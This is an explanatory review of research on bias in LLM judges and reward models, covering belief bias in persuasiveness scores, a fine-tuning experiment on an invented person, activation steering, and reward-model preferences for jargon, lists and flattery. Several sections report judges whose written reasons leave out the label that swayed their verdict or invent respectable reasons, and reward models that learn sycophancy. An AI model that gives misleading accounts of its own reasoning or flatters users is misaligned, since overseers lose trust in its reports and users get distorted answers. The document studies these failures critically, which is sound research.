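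Larger models don't do better here. Gemma 2's two sizes have almost the same gap, the larger Qwen2.5 has a wider gap than the smaller, and DeepSeek v3.2, by far the largest open model in the table, has the second-widest gap. On the syllogisms, by contrast, another DeepSeek model, V3.1, was 96% accurate. Evidently, a model that can separate logic from belief when asked about logic won't necessarily do so when it rates persuasiveness.

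Zahraei and colleagues also tried four versions of the prompt, including one with an instruction to judge the rhetoric regardless of agreement. None of them removed the gap for harmful claims or misinformation. According to the website, explicit instructions to be independent made the bias worse in 35–43% of conditions. An instruction with no effect would make the bias slightly worse about half the time by chance, so the instructions may have helped a little.

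### How the gap grows in training

Tulu 3 is useful for finding out where the gap comes from because its developers published the model at several stages of training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate good example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. It applies the same penalty as a reward model, −ln P, but without a separate reward model, because it defines an answer's score as

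r = β × ln(probability of the answer now / its probability before this stage)

where β is a constant. The model lowers the penalty by becoming more likely to write the preferred answers and less likely to write the rejected ones. The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), rewards answers that a program can check, for example in mathematics.

These are the average gaps over the four prompts:

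| Stage | Harmful claims | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1.88 | 2.43 |
| DPO | 2.40 | 3.24 |
| RLVR | 2.41 | 3.17 |

DPO widened both gaps by about 30%, but more than three quarters of the final gap was already there after SFT, even though Zahraei and colleagues call DPO the critical stage. Some of the gap may come from pretraining, when a model learns facts such as that bleach is poisonous. Measuring the gap before SFT would help test this, although a model at that stage often follows rating instructions poorly.

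They also argue that the training data, not the optimization method, causes the gap, because it survives all three stages. This is plausible but hard to infer from these numbers, since each stage changed both the data and the method. A cleaner test would be to continue supervised fine-tuning on DPO's preferred answers and check whether the gap widens by the same amount as with DPO.

### Are the judges only tracking truth?

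Giving false claims lower scores can be justified, since a judge should find the case for drinking bleach less convincing than the case against it. In most of the pairs above, the judge prefers the true version, so the scores can't show whether it responds to truth or to whatever it learned in training.

To separate the two, Zahraei and colleagues invented a person, Dr. Soriel Anvik. They trained one copy of OLMo 3 7B on 1,002 documents praising him and another on 836 criticizing him. Then they asked each copy to rate how persuasive claims and arguments about him were.

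The copy that had read the praise gave bare compliments about 1.2 points more than before, on average, and strong arguments against him about 1.1 points less. The copy that had read the criticism gave bare insults about 1.3 points more and compliments 1.7 less. (The averages are for particular prompts, so they aren't exactly comparable.)

This is good evidence against the defence. Anvik doesn't exist, so neither copy can know more about him than the other, but one copy's persuasiveness rating for the same sentence rose while the other's fell. A general shift towards higher or lower scores after training can't explain this either, because the scores for compliments and insults moved in opposite directions.

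But the experiment doesn't settle whether a judge should use its beliefs. Someone who had read a thousand favourable documents about a stranger, and nothing else, would have some reason to think well of him. The experiment shows that a judge's scores follow its training even when there is no fact of the matter. A company that fine-tuned a judge on its own press releases might unintentionally make it rate arguments for the company as more persuasive.

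The training was also unusually repetitive. Fine-tuning usually makes only a few passes through the documents, but the first copy went through them 40 times, changing only a small set of added parameters. The second went through them 500 times, or 418,000 readings in all, with every parameter free to change. So much repetition might teach a model to link Anvik's name with certain words without forming anything like a belief about him. Zahraei and colleagues found that the effect was stable from pass 100 to pass 500, so the last 400 passes weren't needed to produce it, but 100 is still far more than usual. A more realistic test would mix the documents into ordinary training text and show each one once or twice.

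The website's largest examples, where scores moved by 6 points, deserve less weight than the averages. Before any training on Anvik, the original model gave "Soriel Anvik is compassionate" a 7 in one experiment and "Soriel Anvik is smart" a 1 in the other, though both are one-line compliments about a stranger. Either the model's scores were erratic or the prompts differed, and in both cases a single sentence's score can change a lot for reasons unrelated to the documents.

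Without extra training, Gemma 2 9B gave "Black people should be allowed to own property" a 7 and the same sentence about white people a 1, on the grounds that it "perpetuates racism". Both statements are obviously right, so a concern for truth can't explain the difference. Zahraei and colleagues connect such results with safety training data. In WildJailbreak, a widely used dataset, they counted 42 claims of white superiority that models are meant to refuse and none of black superiority. A model trained on this data might learn to distrust any sentence that demands something for white people, but counting examples can't prove that this happened.

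### Essays, debates and fact-checks

Zahraei and colleagues repeated the test in three other tasks, with seven models, 100 false claims and 100 harmful stereotypes. Four models appear in all the website's result tables:

| Model | Bare claims: gap (harmful) | Essays: gap (harmful) | Debates: gap (harmful) | Fact-checks: document overridden (misinformation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.86 | 3.40 | 2.22 | 90% |
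| GPT-4o mini | 1.57 | 2.76 | 2.05 | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.68 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 89% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 1.83 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 19% |

The four models behave similarly on bare claims but very differently on everything else. The conclusion had almost no effect on how Llama 3.1 8B marked essays, yet the model rejected nearly every document that contradicted its beliefs. A judge's belief bias on one task therefore poorly predicts its bias on another, so anyone using a judge for essays should test it on essays.

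The judges marked well-written essays that had the same structure but different conclusions. If the rubric covers only the writing, marking an essay down for its conclusion is an error, and Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o mini did badly by this standard. But most real rubrics also cover the use of evidence. An essay for a false claim has to rely on false or misleading evidence somewhere, so under such a rubric part of the difference in marks could be correct. Essays on contested questions, like the one about Mill Road, would be the clearest test, because neither side needs to get its facts wrong.

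**Debates.** Two debaters gave speeches with the same structure, and the judges scored the one on the true side higher. Swapping the speakers' positions didn't remove the effect, so it wasn't due to their order. In a school debate this would be unfair, since students don't usually choose their side. If the purpose of the debate is to find out the truth, favouring the true side gets the right answer, but the judge is relying on what it believed before the debate began. It would be just as confident when its belief was wrong. (*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* studies the debaters' own beliefs.)

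Asking the judges to reason explicitly often increased their bias. OLMo 3 7B's gap in debates rose from 0.36 to 2.86, and the bias grew in 40% of conditions across the tasks. In their reasoning, the models cited factual accuracy instead of the rhetoric. Reasoning had the opposite effect on GPT-5-nano with syllogisms. Perhaps reasoning helps when the model has an exact rule to apply, but otherwise gives it more room to use background knowledge about the topic.

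**Fact-checks.** The judges received a document, presented as authoritative, that supported a claim they had learned to reject, and they often followed their training instead of the document. Whether this is a fault depends on the question. A judge asked whether the document supports the claim should say yes, regardless of its training. But if the question is whether the claim is true, the judge would be right to reject a document recommending bleach, and Gemma's 90% might be the best result in the table. Following training is still dangerous when the document is right and the training is out of date, for example after a drug's approved dose has changed. Of the three sets of results, the fact-checks are the weakest evidence of unfairness, and the paper's abstract cites only the essay and debate results as confirmation of the bias.

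### What "persuasive" means

The word "persuasive" is ambiguous, which weakens the main result. A "persuasive" text can be one that is skilfully written, one that would change readers' minds, or one that should change them. Truth is irrelevant to the first meaning, usually helps with the second, and matters a great deal for the third.

The second meaning can at least be measured. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) gives models a post and a reply, asks whether the reply would change the original poster's mind, and compares the answers with human labels. It counts accepted replies that didn't work separately from rejected replies that did. A judge that followed its own beliefs would probably accept failed replies it agreed with and reject successful replies it disagreed with.

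Ambiguity doesn't explain all of the gap, though. Under any of the three meanings, "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" gives a person who believes otherwise no reason to reconsider, so it might deserve a 2 but hardly a 6. Zahraei and colleagues also looked at judges' explanations for scoring bare assertions 5 or more. In 88% of them, the judge noted that evidence was missing and gave the high score anyway, often because the claim was generally accepted. In these cases, the judge seems to have rated whether the claim was true instead of how persuasive it was.

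The human ratings show that people can read the instruction as intended. The syllogism experiments suggest that people might be less impartial about longer arguments, where separating the reasoning from the conclusion takes more effort.

### Testing current leading models

Many of the models in these experiments have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and none is among the leading models of late 2026. The near-perfect syllogism scores suggest that newer models can set their beliefs aside when they have to. Whether they do so as judges is an open question. A convincing test would need several things:

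1. A measure of what each model believes. The experimenter would ask about every claim in a separate conversation, because two models may disagree about which conclusion is welcome.
2. Strong and weak arguments for both sides of each topic.
3. Topics where truth can't justify a gap. The 473 subjective claims in ConvinceQA would be a good start. Invented local disputes, about which a model has no opinion, would show how large a gap arises from the wording alone.
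4. Separate questions about whether the conclusion is true, whether the reasons support it, and whether the text is well written.
5. Human raters from both sides of each contested issue, scoring the same texts under the same instructions.

The test needn't be very large. Suppose the difference between a judge's scores for the two sides of a topic has a standard deviation of 2 points across topics. For an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of half a point at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs about (2.8 × 2 / 0.5)² ≈ 125 topics.

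Separate questions about the conclusion and the prose would be the most useful part, because they would show whether the judge can rate one independently of the other. If it rates a false conclusion as false but gives the essay full marks for its prose, developers could fix much of the problem with a clearer rubric. If it still marks down the prose on the side it disagrees with, especially on subjective topics, a clearer rubric won't be enough.

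## What judges' explanations and internal activations reveal

Most judges give a short reason with each verdict, and a supervisor can sometimes use these reasons to spot verdicts that rest on tone, labels or a welcome conclusion. For example, some of the judges that rated claims for persuasiveness wrote that evidence was missing and still gave a high score, which a careful reader would notice. But a cue can also change a verdict without appearing in the explanation, so researchers have started to look inside the models as well. They have found a way a model could confuse a believable conclusion with a valid argument, though only in open models and on short logic problems.

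### Labels that never appear in the reasons

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, attached made-up labels to pairs of texts. Some labels gave a source (a human expert, a human, an LLM or unknown) and others a date (1950 or 2025). GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each judged 100 pairs of answers to questions from Reddit and 100 pairs of short stories, and gave a brief reason for each choice. Then the researchers swapped the two labels and left everything else the same. These are some of the results:

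| Judge and texts | Labels | First text chosen when it has the first label | First text chosen when it has the second label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answers | 2025 / 1950 | 72% | 42% | 30 |
| GPT-4o, answers | Expert / unknown | 62% | 44% | 18 |
| GPT-4o, stories | Human / LLM | 78% | 62% | 16 |
| Gemini, answers | 2025 / 1950 | 58% | 42% | 16 |
| Gemini, stories | Human / LLM | 83% | 61% | 22 |
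| Gemini, stories | 2025 / 1950 | 77% | 73% | 4 |

The last column shows the minimum number of verdicts per 100 that changed, since changes in opposite directions cancel out. The differences across all 17 label swaps in the study add up to 180, so the labels changed at least 180 of 1,700 verdicts. The smallest differences could be due to chance.

None of the judges' explanations mentioned a label. They discussed clarity, fluency and completeness instead. The label probably made no difference in most cases, but it changed the outcome in at least 180, and a supervisor who read both explanations would not have known.

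Using the labels is sometimes reasonable. Judges were prompted to consider correctness on the Reddit questions, and an answer from 1950 may well be out of date. That justification is weaker for stories. In either case, a supervisor who doesn't know that a label affected the judgment won't think to check whether the label was true.

The judges had room for only a brief reason, and a longer one might have included more admissions. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint the model received. It also shows that automatic counts of such admissions can be very unreliable. When a small LLM searched 100 pieces of reasoning for them, only 36% of those it flagged were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Marioriyad and colleagues don't explain how they counted, but even a detector this poor would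 probably have found some admissions if they were common.

High acknowledgement isn't a good target in itself, because a judge that ignores a label has nothing to acknowledge. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), which uses the same two measures, calls for acknowledgement only where it is relevant. Changing the input is a safer way to test for hidden influences. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) automates this by having a model suggest features that might matter, varying each one, and keeping those that change decisions but rarely appear in the reasoning.

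### When a judge makes up a reason

An explanation can also replace the real influence with a more respectable one, for example by praising a confident summary for its "precision". Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, call this rationalization. Since nobody can observe a judge's true reasons directly, they test something simpler. Let X be the texts and C a cue that carries no evidence about them, such as a source label. A judge is "cue-invariant" if changing C affects neither its verdict r nor the measurable properties φ of its explanation e:

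P(r | X, C) = P(r | X)

E[φ(e) | X, C] = E[φ(e) | X]

The experimenter varies the cue C and keeps X fixed, so any systematic change must come from the cue. Passing the test doesn't prove that a judge's explanations are accurate, because a judge could be unaffected by every label and still give reasons that played no part in its verdict.

The experiment had five conditions: no labels, labels that name the source, the same labels swapped, a meaningless but official-looking badge, and swapped labels that the experimenter later corrects. In the main test, the same LLM wrote both summaries in each pair as paraphrases of each other. The labels attributed one to an LLM and the other to an older program that extracts sentences. The table shows how often five small open models chose summary 1.

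| Judge | No labels | Summary 1 labelled "LLM" | Labels swapped | Meaningless badge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 100% | 80% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 86% | 76% | 68% |
| Mistral 7B | 55% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46% | 75% | 75% | 23% |
| Zephyr 7B | 51% | 100% | 100% | 92% |

Adding labels clearly changed the verdicts. A judge that simply favoured work labelled "LLM" should have switched to summary 2 when the labels were swapped, but none did. Something else about the labelled prompts must have moved the judges towards summary 1.

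The pairs also make the labels' effect look larger than it would usually be. Two people compared 100 of the pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties. The judges could also answer "Tie" but never did, so they chose between nearly identical texts with little except the labels to go on.

The evidence about the explanations is weaker. For pairs where the verdict stayed the same, Tapwal and colleagues measured whether each explanation was closer in meaning to a description of the favoured label (scored 1) or of the other label (scored 0). Mistral averaged about 0.43, Llama 0.25 to 0.35, and the other three no more than about 0.10. All of these averages are below the 0.5 that choosing at random would give, though the paper treats the higher ones as signs of rationalization. The scores would show that the labels shaped the wording only if they were higher than the scores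 for explanations written without labels.

A second measure, of how much the explanations changed, ranged from 0.75 to 0.81. A score of 0.5 already means two texts are unrelated, so these figures seem too high for two explanations of the same verdict.

In another test, closer to the question of tone, they rewrote one summary to sound more assertive without changing its facts, which moved 4 to 11 verdicts per 100 towards it. Padding a summary had an effect of the same size. Confident wording therefore seems to have a modest influence on these judges. Between 48% and 67% of the explanations fitted the confident wording, for example by treating certainty as precision.

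### Making the judge collect evidence first

Tapwal and colleagues also tried two remedies. The first was to tell the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. This helped without labels, when the judges called 71–84% of the pairs ties, but the figure fell to 8–22% with labels. The list of criteria may have given the judges more ways to justify a preference, and it also made them more sensitive to confident wording.

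The second remedy, Proof-Before-Preference, has three steps:

1. The judge writes notes on each criterion, quoting the passages that support them, and gives no verdict.
2. It scores each summary from 0 to 5 using only these notes, which it can no longer change.
3. It adds up the scores and gives a verdict that refers to the notes.

With this method, the judges declared ties in 82–94% of pairs without labels and in about the same share with labels. Confident wording changed at most 2% of verdicts. When the experimenter corrected swapped labels, the judges changed 5–22% of their verdicts, compared with 76–85% under the plain prompt.

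This is promising, but the right answer for most of these pairs was a tie, so the test doesn't measure how well judges detect real differences in quality. The results also have no confidence intervals, and all five judges have between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

### Activations, directions and steering

Researchers can examine the numbers a judge computes instead of reading what it writes. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every word or part of a word as a list of numbers called activations. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each list contains 4,096 numbers.

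Researchers can treat a text's activations as the coordinates of a point. If the points for two kinds of text tend to lie in different regions, the line from one group's average to the other's gives a direction. For example, researchers find a direction for validity by subtracting the average activations for arguments the model labels invalid from the average for those it labels valid.

Suppose there were only two numbers instead of thousands:

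| | Average when the model answers "yes" | Average when it answers "no" | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the argument valid? | (3, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Is the statement true? | (2, 3) | (1, 1) | (1, 2) |

Cosine similarity measures how similar two directions are. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For the directions (2, 1) and (1, 2), it is (2×1 + 1×2) / (√5 × √5) = 0.8.

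Steering means adding a direction to the activations while the model is running, so that the later layers work from the changed activations. If we add the truth direction (1, 2) to a typical invalid argument at (1, 1), it moves to (2, 3). Its position along the validity direction rises from 2×1 + 1×1 = 3 to 2×2 + 1×3 = 7. The midpoint between the "valid" and "invalid" averages is 5.5, so a model that uses this midpoint as its threshold would now classify the argument as valid, although its logic hasn't changed.

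### Validity and plausibility overlap

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* looked for this kind of overlap in ten open models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models decided whether 1,280 syllogisms were valid and, separately, whether statements such as "Some dogs are cats" were true. The paper's measure of belief bias averages the effects of believability on valid and invalid arguments, weighting them equally, as SemEval's measure does.

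When the models answered immediately, the bias was 34.8 points for Qwen2.5 32B and 21.3 points for Qwen3 14B. In the layers where steering worked well, the similarity between the validity and plausibility directions in these two models was between 0.48 and 0.64. The directions for two unrelated yes-or-no tasks, about harmful requests and about word categories, had similarities to the validity direction between −0.17 and 0.13. This suggests that the overlap between validity and plausibility isn't just a general direction for answering "yes".

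Steering provided causal evidence. In nine of the ten models, steering along the plausibility direction in at least one layer reversed more than three quarters of the validity judgments. Steering along the validity direction also changed which statements the models called true. In the smallest Qwen3 model, it changed about half of the answers.

The study suggests that the overlap comes from training data, because most valid arguments that people write also have true premises. A model that rarely sees a valid argument with false premises has few examples from which to learn the difference between validity and true premises. This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it.

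The researchers did test a correction. For each layer, they subtracted the model's average activations during the truth task from those during the validity task. They then added 1.5 times this difference to the activations at one layer while the model judged validity. Without retraining, the bias fell from 34.8 to 7.2 points in Qwen2.5 32B and from 21.3 to 4.3 in Qwen3 14B. Accuracy barely changed in the first model (81.6% to 82.2%). In the second it reportedly rose from 86.5% to 96.7%, but the paper's main table gives 96.7% for that model with step-by-step reasoning, so the higher figure may be a copying error. The researchers also chose the layer because it did well on bias and accuracy, which could make the correction look better than it is.

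### Bias directions in judges that give scores

The syllogism study examined models solving logic problems. *Inside the Unfair Judge* applied similar methods to judges that score answers from 1 to 10. It used 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks and added seven kinds of cue to the answers, each in a favourable and an unfavourable version. The table shows how much each cue changed Llama 3.1 8B's average score, which was 5.84 without cues.

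| Cue | Example of the unfavourable version | Unfavourable | Favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority opinion | A note that only 19% of reviewers rated the answer highly | −1.56 | −0.46 |
| Author's identity | A note that the author is an extremist | −0.94 | −0.19 |
| Authority | "Citation needed" marks and a note that no source supports the claims | −0.79 | +0.02 |
| Length | A shorter version | −0.60 | +0.16 |
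| Revision | A note that no human has reviewed this AI output | −0.57 | +0.77 |
| Prestige | "GPT-2" in front of the answer | −0.38 | +0.01 |
| Sentiment | Irritated, gloomy wording | −0.07 | +0.17 |

To find the direction for a cue, the researchers kept only the cases where the cue had moved the score at least two points the expected way. They subtracted the activations for the original answer from those for the altered one and summarized the differences as a single direction. They also tried other methods, such as finding the boundary that best separates ordinary activations from the most unusual biased ones. A single direction is a simplification, since the main one accounted for only 39–47% of the variation and it took five to cover 83–89%.

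Adding the direction for an unfavourable majority to Llama's activations for clean answers shifted its scores by 3.43 points, about twice as much as the written note did. A random direction of the same size shifted them by 0.31. Subtracting the majority direction from the activations for biased answers removed 61% of the shift, or 51% on examples that the researchers hadn't used to find the direction. Using the directions for other cues instead changed scores by 1.38 points, so the biases seem to overlap only partly.

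The activations also helped predict which answers would lose at least one point. On three benchmarks not used in training, the predictor correctly ranked a marked-down answer against a fairly scored one about 82% of the time. GPT-4o mini, which was given only the text, did so about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A supervisor with access to the activations may therefore spot biased scores that someone reading the answers would miss. However, the benchmarks had new questions but the same seven kinds of cue as the training data, so the predictor might not work on unfamiliar cues.

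### Why sentiment had so little effect

The small figure for sentiment is surprising because emotional tone had the largest effect in the tests by Lukassen and colleagues. *Inside the Unfair Judge* doesn't test why the figure is small, but its examples suggest a reason. The notes about reviewers and missing sources present the answer as unpopular or unsupported. The sentiment version of an answer about a man lying on moss only calls the moss "wretched" and the forest "miserable", and the reasoning stays easy to follow. The favourable version adds scholarly words such as "biome" rather than cheerful ones.

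The rewriting was also cleaner than in many studies. People compared 250 of the sentiment rewrites with the originals and rated their overall quality at 2.97 on average, where 3 means equal. This fits the suspicion that lost clarity caused some of the tone effect in Lukassen and colleagues' tests. But those tests used pairs of answers, which may have made the tone stand out more. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which explanation matters more.

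Unfavourable wording sometimes lowered a score by two points or more, even though the average was −0.07. We know this because the paper had enough such cases to calculate directions for unfavourable sentiment. However, it didn't report steering along these directions, so it has no causal evidence about tone.

The larger figures need some caution too. The prompts printed in the paper include the answer but not the question. If the judge saw nothing else, it had little to check the answer against, and a note about reviewers' opinions would be useful information. Such notes didn't lead people to lower their ratings, which the paper treats as evidence that the judge was biased. But the people compared the two versions directly and could see that the answers were the same, while the judge scored each version separately.

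### From a shared direction to a verdict

These experiments show how a judge could confuse two things, but not how often this decides a verdict in ordinary use. Steering shows that a certain change to the activations changes the answer, but an ordinary essay may never change them in that way or by that much. Similarly, *Inside the Unfair Judge* claims that its directions are sufficient to produce biased scores, but not that they are the only way to produce them.

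In the syllogism study, across 57 combinations of model and prompt, a 0.1 increase in the similarity between the directions went with about 5.6 more points of bias, so the overlap does seem to matter. But letting the models reason step by step reduced the bias in Qwen3 14B from 21.3 points to 1.4, while across the ten models the similarity did not differ significantly between the two ways of prompting. The directions can evidently overlap without causing many wrong answers, so measuring only the overlap would overestimate the problem.

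Both studies needed access to the models' internals. *Inside the Unfair Judge* tested seven judges but examined the activations of only three, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B. For three of the cues, the directions in these models had similarities of 0.47 to 0.62 after the researchers aligned the models' activations, so a correction built for one judge would probably work less well on another. Unfavourable cues lowered GPT-4.1's scores by 0.36 points on average, compared with 0.85 for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers couldn't examine GPT-4.1's internals to find out why, but developers could do this with their own models.

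Connecting the internal evidence to the unfair essay scores would require studying both in the same judge. Researchers could find the judge's plausibility direction using simple true and false statements, then have it score equally well-argued essays for welcome and unwelcome conclusions. If the unwelcome essays' activations lay further towards "false", and removing that difference closed the gap in scores, the gap would probably come from the judge confusing unwelcome conclusions with false ones. If the gap remained, the judge would be penalizing those essays in some other way.

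## What reward models learn from human preferences

A biased reward model can do more harm than a biased judge, because developers use its scores to train other models. Reward models learn from people's votes, and voters seem to like cheerful answers. The models also learn some surface preferences that people don't share, and correcting one can make another worse. But they respond to content too. In one test, two recent reward models preferred sound advice to harmful advice in all 799 pairs.

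### What voters choose

Chatbot Arena ranks chatbots by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to visitors' votes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the formula in 2024. With length as the only style feature, it becomes:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r of A − r of B + g × z))

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

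The votes determine both g, the weight of length, and each chatbot's strength r together. Suppose two chatbots are equally strong and g is 1. If their answers have 40 and 20 tokens (words or parts of words), z is 0.33 and the longer answer should win 58% of the time. If they have 520 and 500 tokens, z is only 0.02 and the longer answer should win about 50.5% of the time.

Length had a larger effect than headings, bold type or lists. Correcting the ranking for these features lowered GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

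In 2025, Arena added emojis and tone to the regression it uses to correct its model ranking. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the answers into five classes of tone, from very negative to very positive, with instructions to ignore how cheerful or gloomy the subject was. A positive tone was associated with more votes, even when the regression left out formatting. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the corrected ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

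Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Arena suggests that this is because some visitors ask a chatbot to mock them. In those conversations a harsh tone is part of the request, so it isn't really a surface feature.

But the cheerful answers may also have been better. The 64% comes from different answers by different chatbots, and stronger chatbots may be more cheerful. The regression adjusts for each chatbot's average strength, but not for differences in quality among its answers. If a chatbot sounded cheerful when it had fixed a visitor's program and subdued when it hadn't, visitors who cared only about the program would still choose the cheerful answers more often, and the regression would attribute that preference to tone. A randomized experiment could avoid this by showing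 visitors the same answer in different tones.

These votes also differ from the verdicts of LLM judges, which often switched away from a good answer after it was rewritten to sound cheerful. Those judges mostly compared maths and science answers, while Arena's visitors ask about anything. Still, training a chatbot on visitors' votes might make it more cheerful, while training it on an LLM judge's verdicts might make it less so.

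### Whether the preferred chatbots are better

Developers often use LLM judges to check whether training on preferences has worked. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) compared judges' preferences with results on SOS-Bench, their collection of more concrete tests. The preferences did not correlate with measured safety, world knowledge or instruction following. A developer could therefore raise a chatbot's score with the judge without improving any of the three.

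The missing correlation doesn't prove that the judges were following style, because a chatbot can become clearer or more useful without knowing any more facts, and a judge might be right to reward that. But Feuer and colleagues report that the judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety, which is harder to defend. They found that supervised fine-tuning strongly affected the concrete measures, especially with more data and more varied prompts.

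### Five features in counterfactual pairs

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built counterfactual pairs for five features to find out what reward models learn from people's choices. The examples here are invented.

| Feature | A rewrite of the Mill Road argument |
|---|---|
| Length | The council should probably consider lowering the limit, by which we mean reducing the maximum speed at which drivers may travel... |
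| Structure | Reasons to lower the limit: 1) braking distance; 2) last year's crashes. |
| Jargon | Velocity reduction would mitigate the quadratic scaling of deceleration distance. |
| Sycophancy | What a brilliant question! You're so right to worry about Mill Road. |
| Vagueness | A lower limit would help with safety in all sorts of ways. |

A language model made each pair in two steps. It rewrote an answer to strengthen one feature, then rewrote the result to remove that feature. The reward model compared the two rewrites without the original, so any polish that the rewriting added should be in both versions.

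The study used 100 questions for each feature. The sycophancy questions expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" The vagueness questions were about language-processing research, where a good answer has to be specific. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The study tested four reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

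It measured skew, the share of pairs in which a model prefers the version with more of the feature, and miscalibration, the share in which the model and the human majority disagree. A model can have the same skew as the human majority and still disagree with it on every pair, if each chooses the version with more jargon in half the pairs but never in the same ones.

The reward models preferred lists 89.5% of the time, but people chose lists about as often, so this preference is less of a bias than it looks. The models disagreed with people on only about 13% of the pairs that tested lists. In Soumik's small test, by contrast, two people had no clear preference for markdown. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs. The average disagreement over all five features was 39.4%.

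Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that some of this disagreement may be noise in the human votes. If a model chose the jargon in 90% of pairs and people chose it in 40%, with no relation between their choices, they would disagree on 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of pairs. A disagreement rate above 50% may therefore arise because the model chooses jargon nearly every time, whatever people think of the particular answer, and doesn't show that its preferences are the reverse of theirs.

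### Sycophancy

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user instead of giving an independent answer. On this test, people chose the sycophantic version about half the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often. The prompted LLM judges chose it 75–85% of the time.

However, the reward models disagreed with people about when to choose flattery on 40.6% of the pairs. When people split evenly, a model whose choices were unrelated to theirs would disagree on 50%, so the reward models did only a little better than that.

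The people in this study were also reading flattery meant for someone else. Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, so they may enjoy the flattery more. A reward model trained on their votes could learn more sycophancy than this comparison suggests.

The sycophantic rewrites can also change both tone and stance. Praising a question changes the tone, but agreeing that modern art is lazy changes the stance and may require different reasons. The results don't show how much the judges responded to each. A cleaner experiment would vary tone and stance independently, so that some answers flatter the user while disagreeing and others agree without flattery.

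### Tracing the preferences to training data

All four reward models were trained on the same collection of preference pairs, Skywork. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of these pairs. When only one of the two answers contained a list, annotators preferred it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they preferred it 54.4% of the time. In the counterfactual pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that training magnifies small imbalances in the data.

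Part of this magnification comes from how the study counts preferences. Annotators' 54.4% preference for jargon corresponds to a score difference of ln(54.4/45.6), or about 0.18. A reward model that learned exactly this difference would score the answer with jargon 0.18 higher whenever two answers differed only in jargon, so its skew would be 100%. When answers also differed in other ways, a difference of 0.18 would seldom decide which one won. We would need the sizes of the score differences, or a conflict test, to know how much jargon matters.

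Small differences are still a problem in training, because a chatbot can add jargon to every answer it writes. If jargon reliably raises scores by 0.18 points and carries no penalty, training will reinforce it.

A correlation in the data also doesn't prove that a model uses the feature. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) used small edits to remove surface patterns from sentences, then checked whether a model's predictions changed. Ten patterns correlated with the labels in a dataset about contradiction and entailment. BERT relied on nine of them, and RoBERTa, a similar model, relied on only six. The method also found suspicious patterns in RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, but that case study didn't include the edits that test reliance.

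### Retraining on counterfactual examples

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to remove the preferences by adding new training pairs. They took pairs in which neither answer showed a feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the chosen answer as the preferred one. They mixed in ordinary Chatbot Arena examples to keep the data from becoming too unusual.

Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Scores on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, hardly changed.

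The rises make sense because the added feature always appears in the worse answer, which trains the reward model to penalize the feature rather than ignore it. This helps when the model gives jargon too much weight, but hurts when it already gives lists about as much weight as people do. Adding the feature equally often to the chosen and rejected answers might train the model to ignore it instead, though the study didn't test this.

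### Reward models and political statements

Reward models can also favour one political side. The main evidence is an older study, *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024), which used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements. The two statements in each pair were on the same topic and as similar as possible in style and length. Three publicly available reward models trained on human preferences all scored the left-leaning statements higher on average.

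To test whether left-leaning annotators explained the reward models' left lean, Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models only to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets: facts from Wikipedia, science questions, questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, and 4,000 simple statements written by language models. They paired each dataset with three sizes of the base model Pythia, and 11 of the 12 combinations leaned left. Larger models usually leaned further left. The 12 results aren't independent, because they share the same political statements and the same family of base models.

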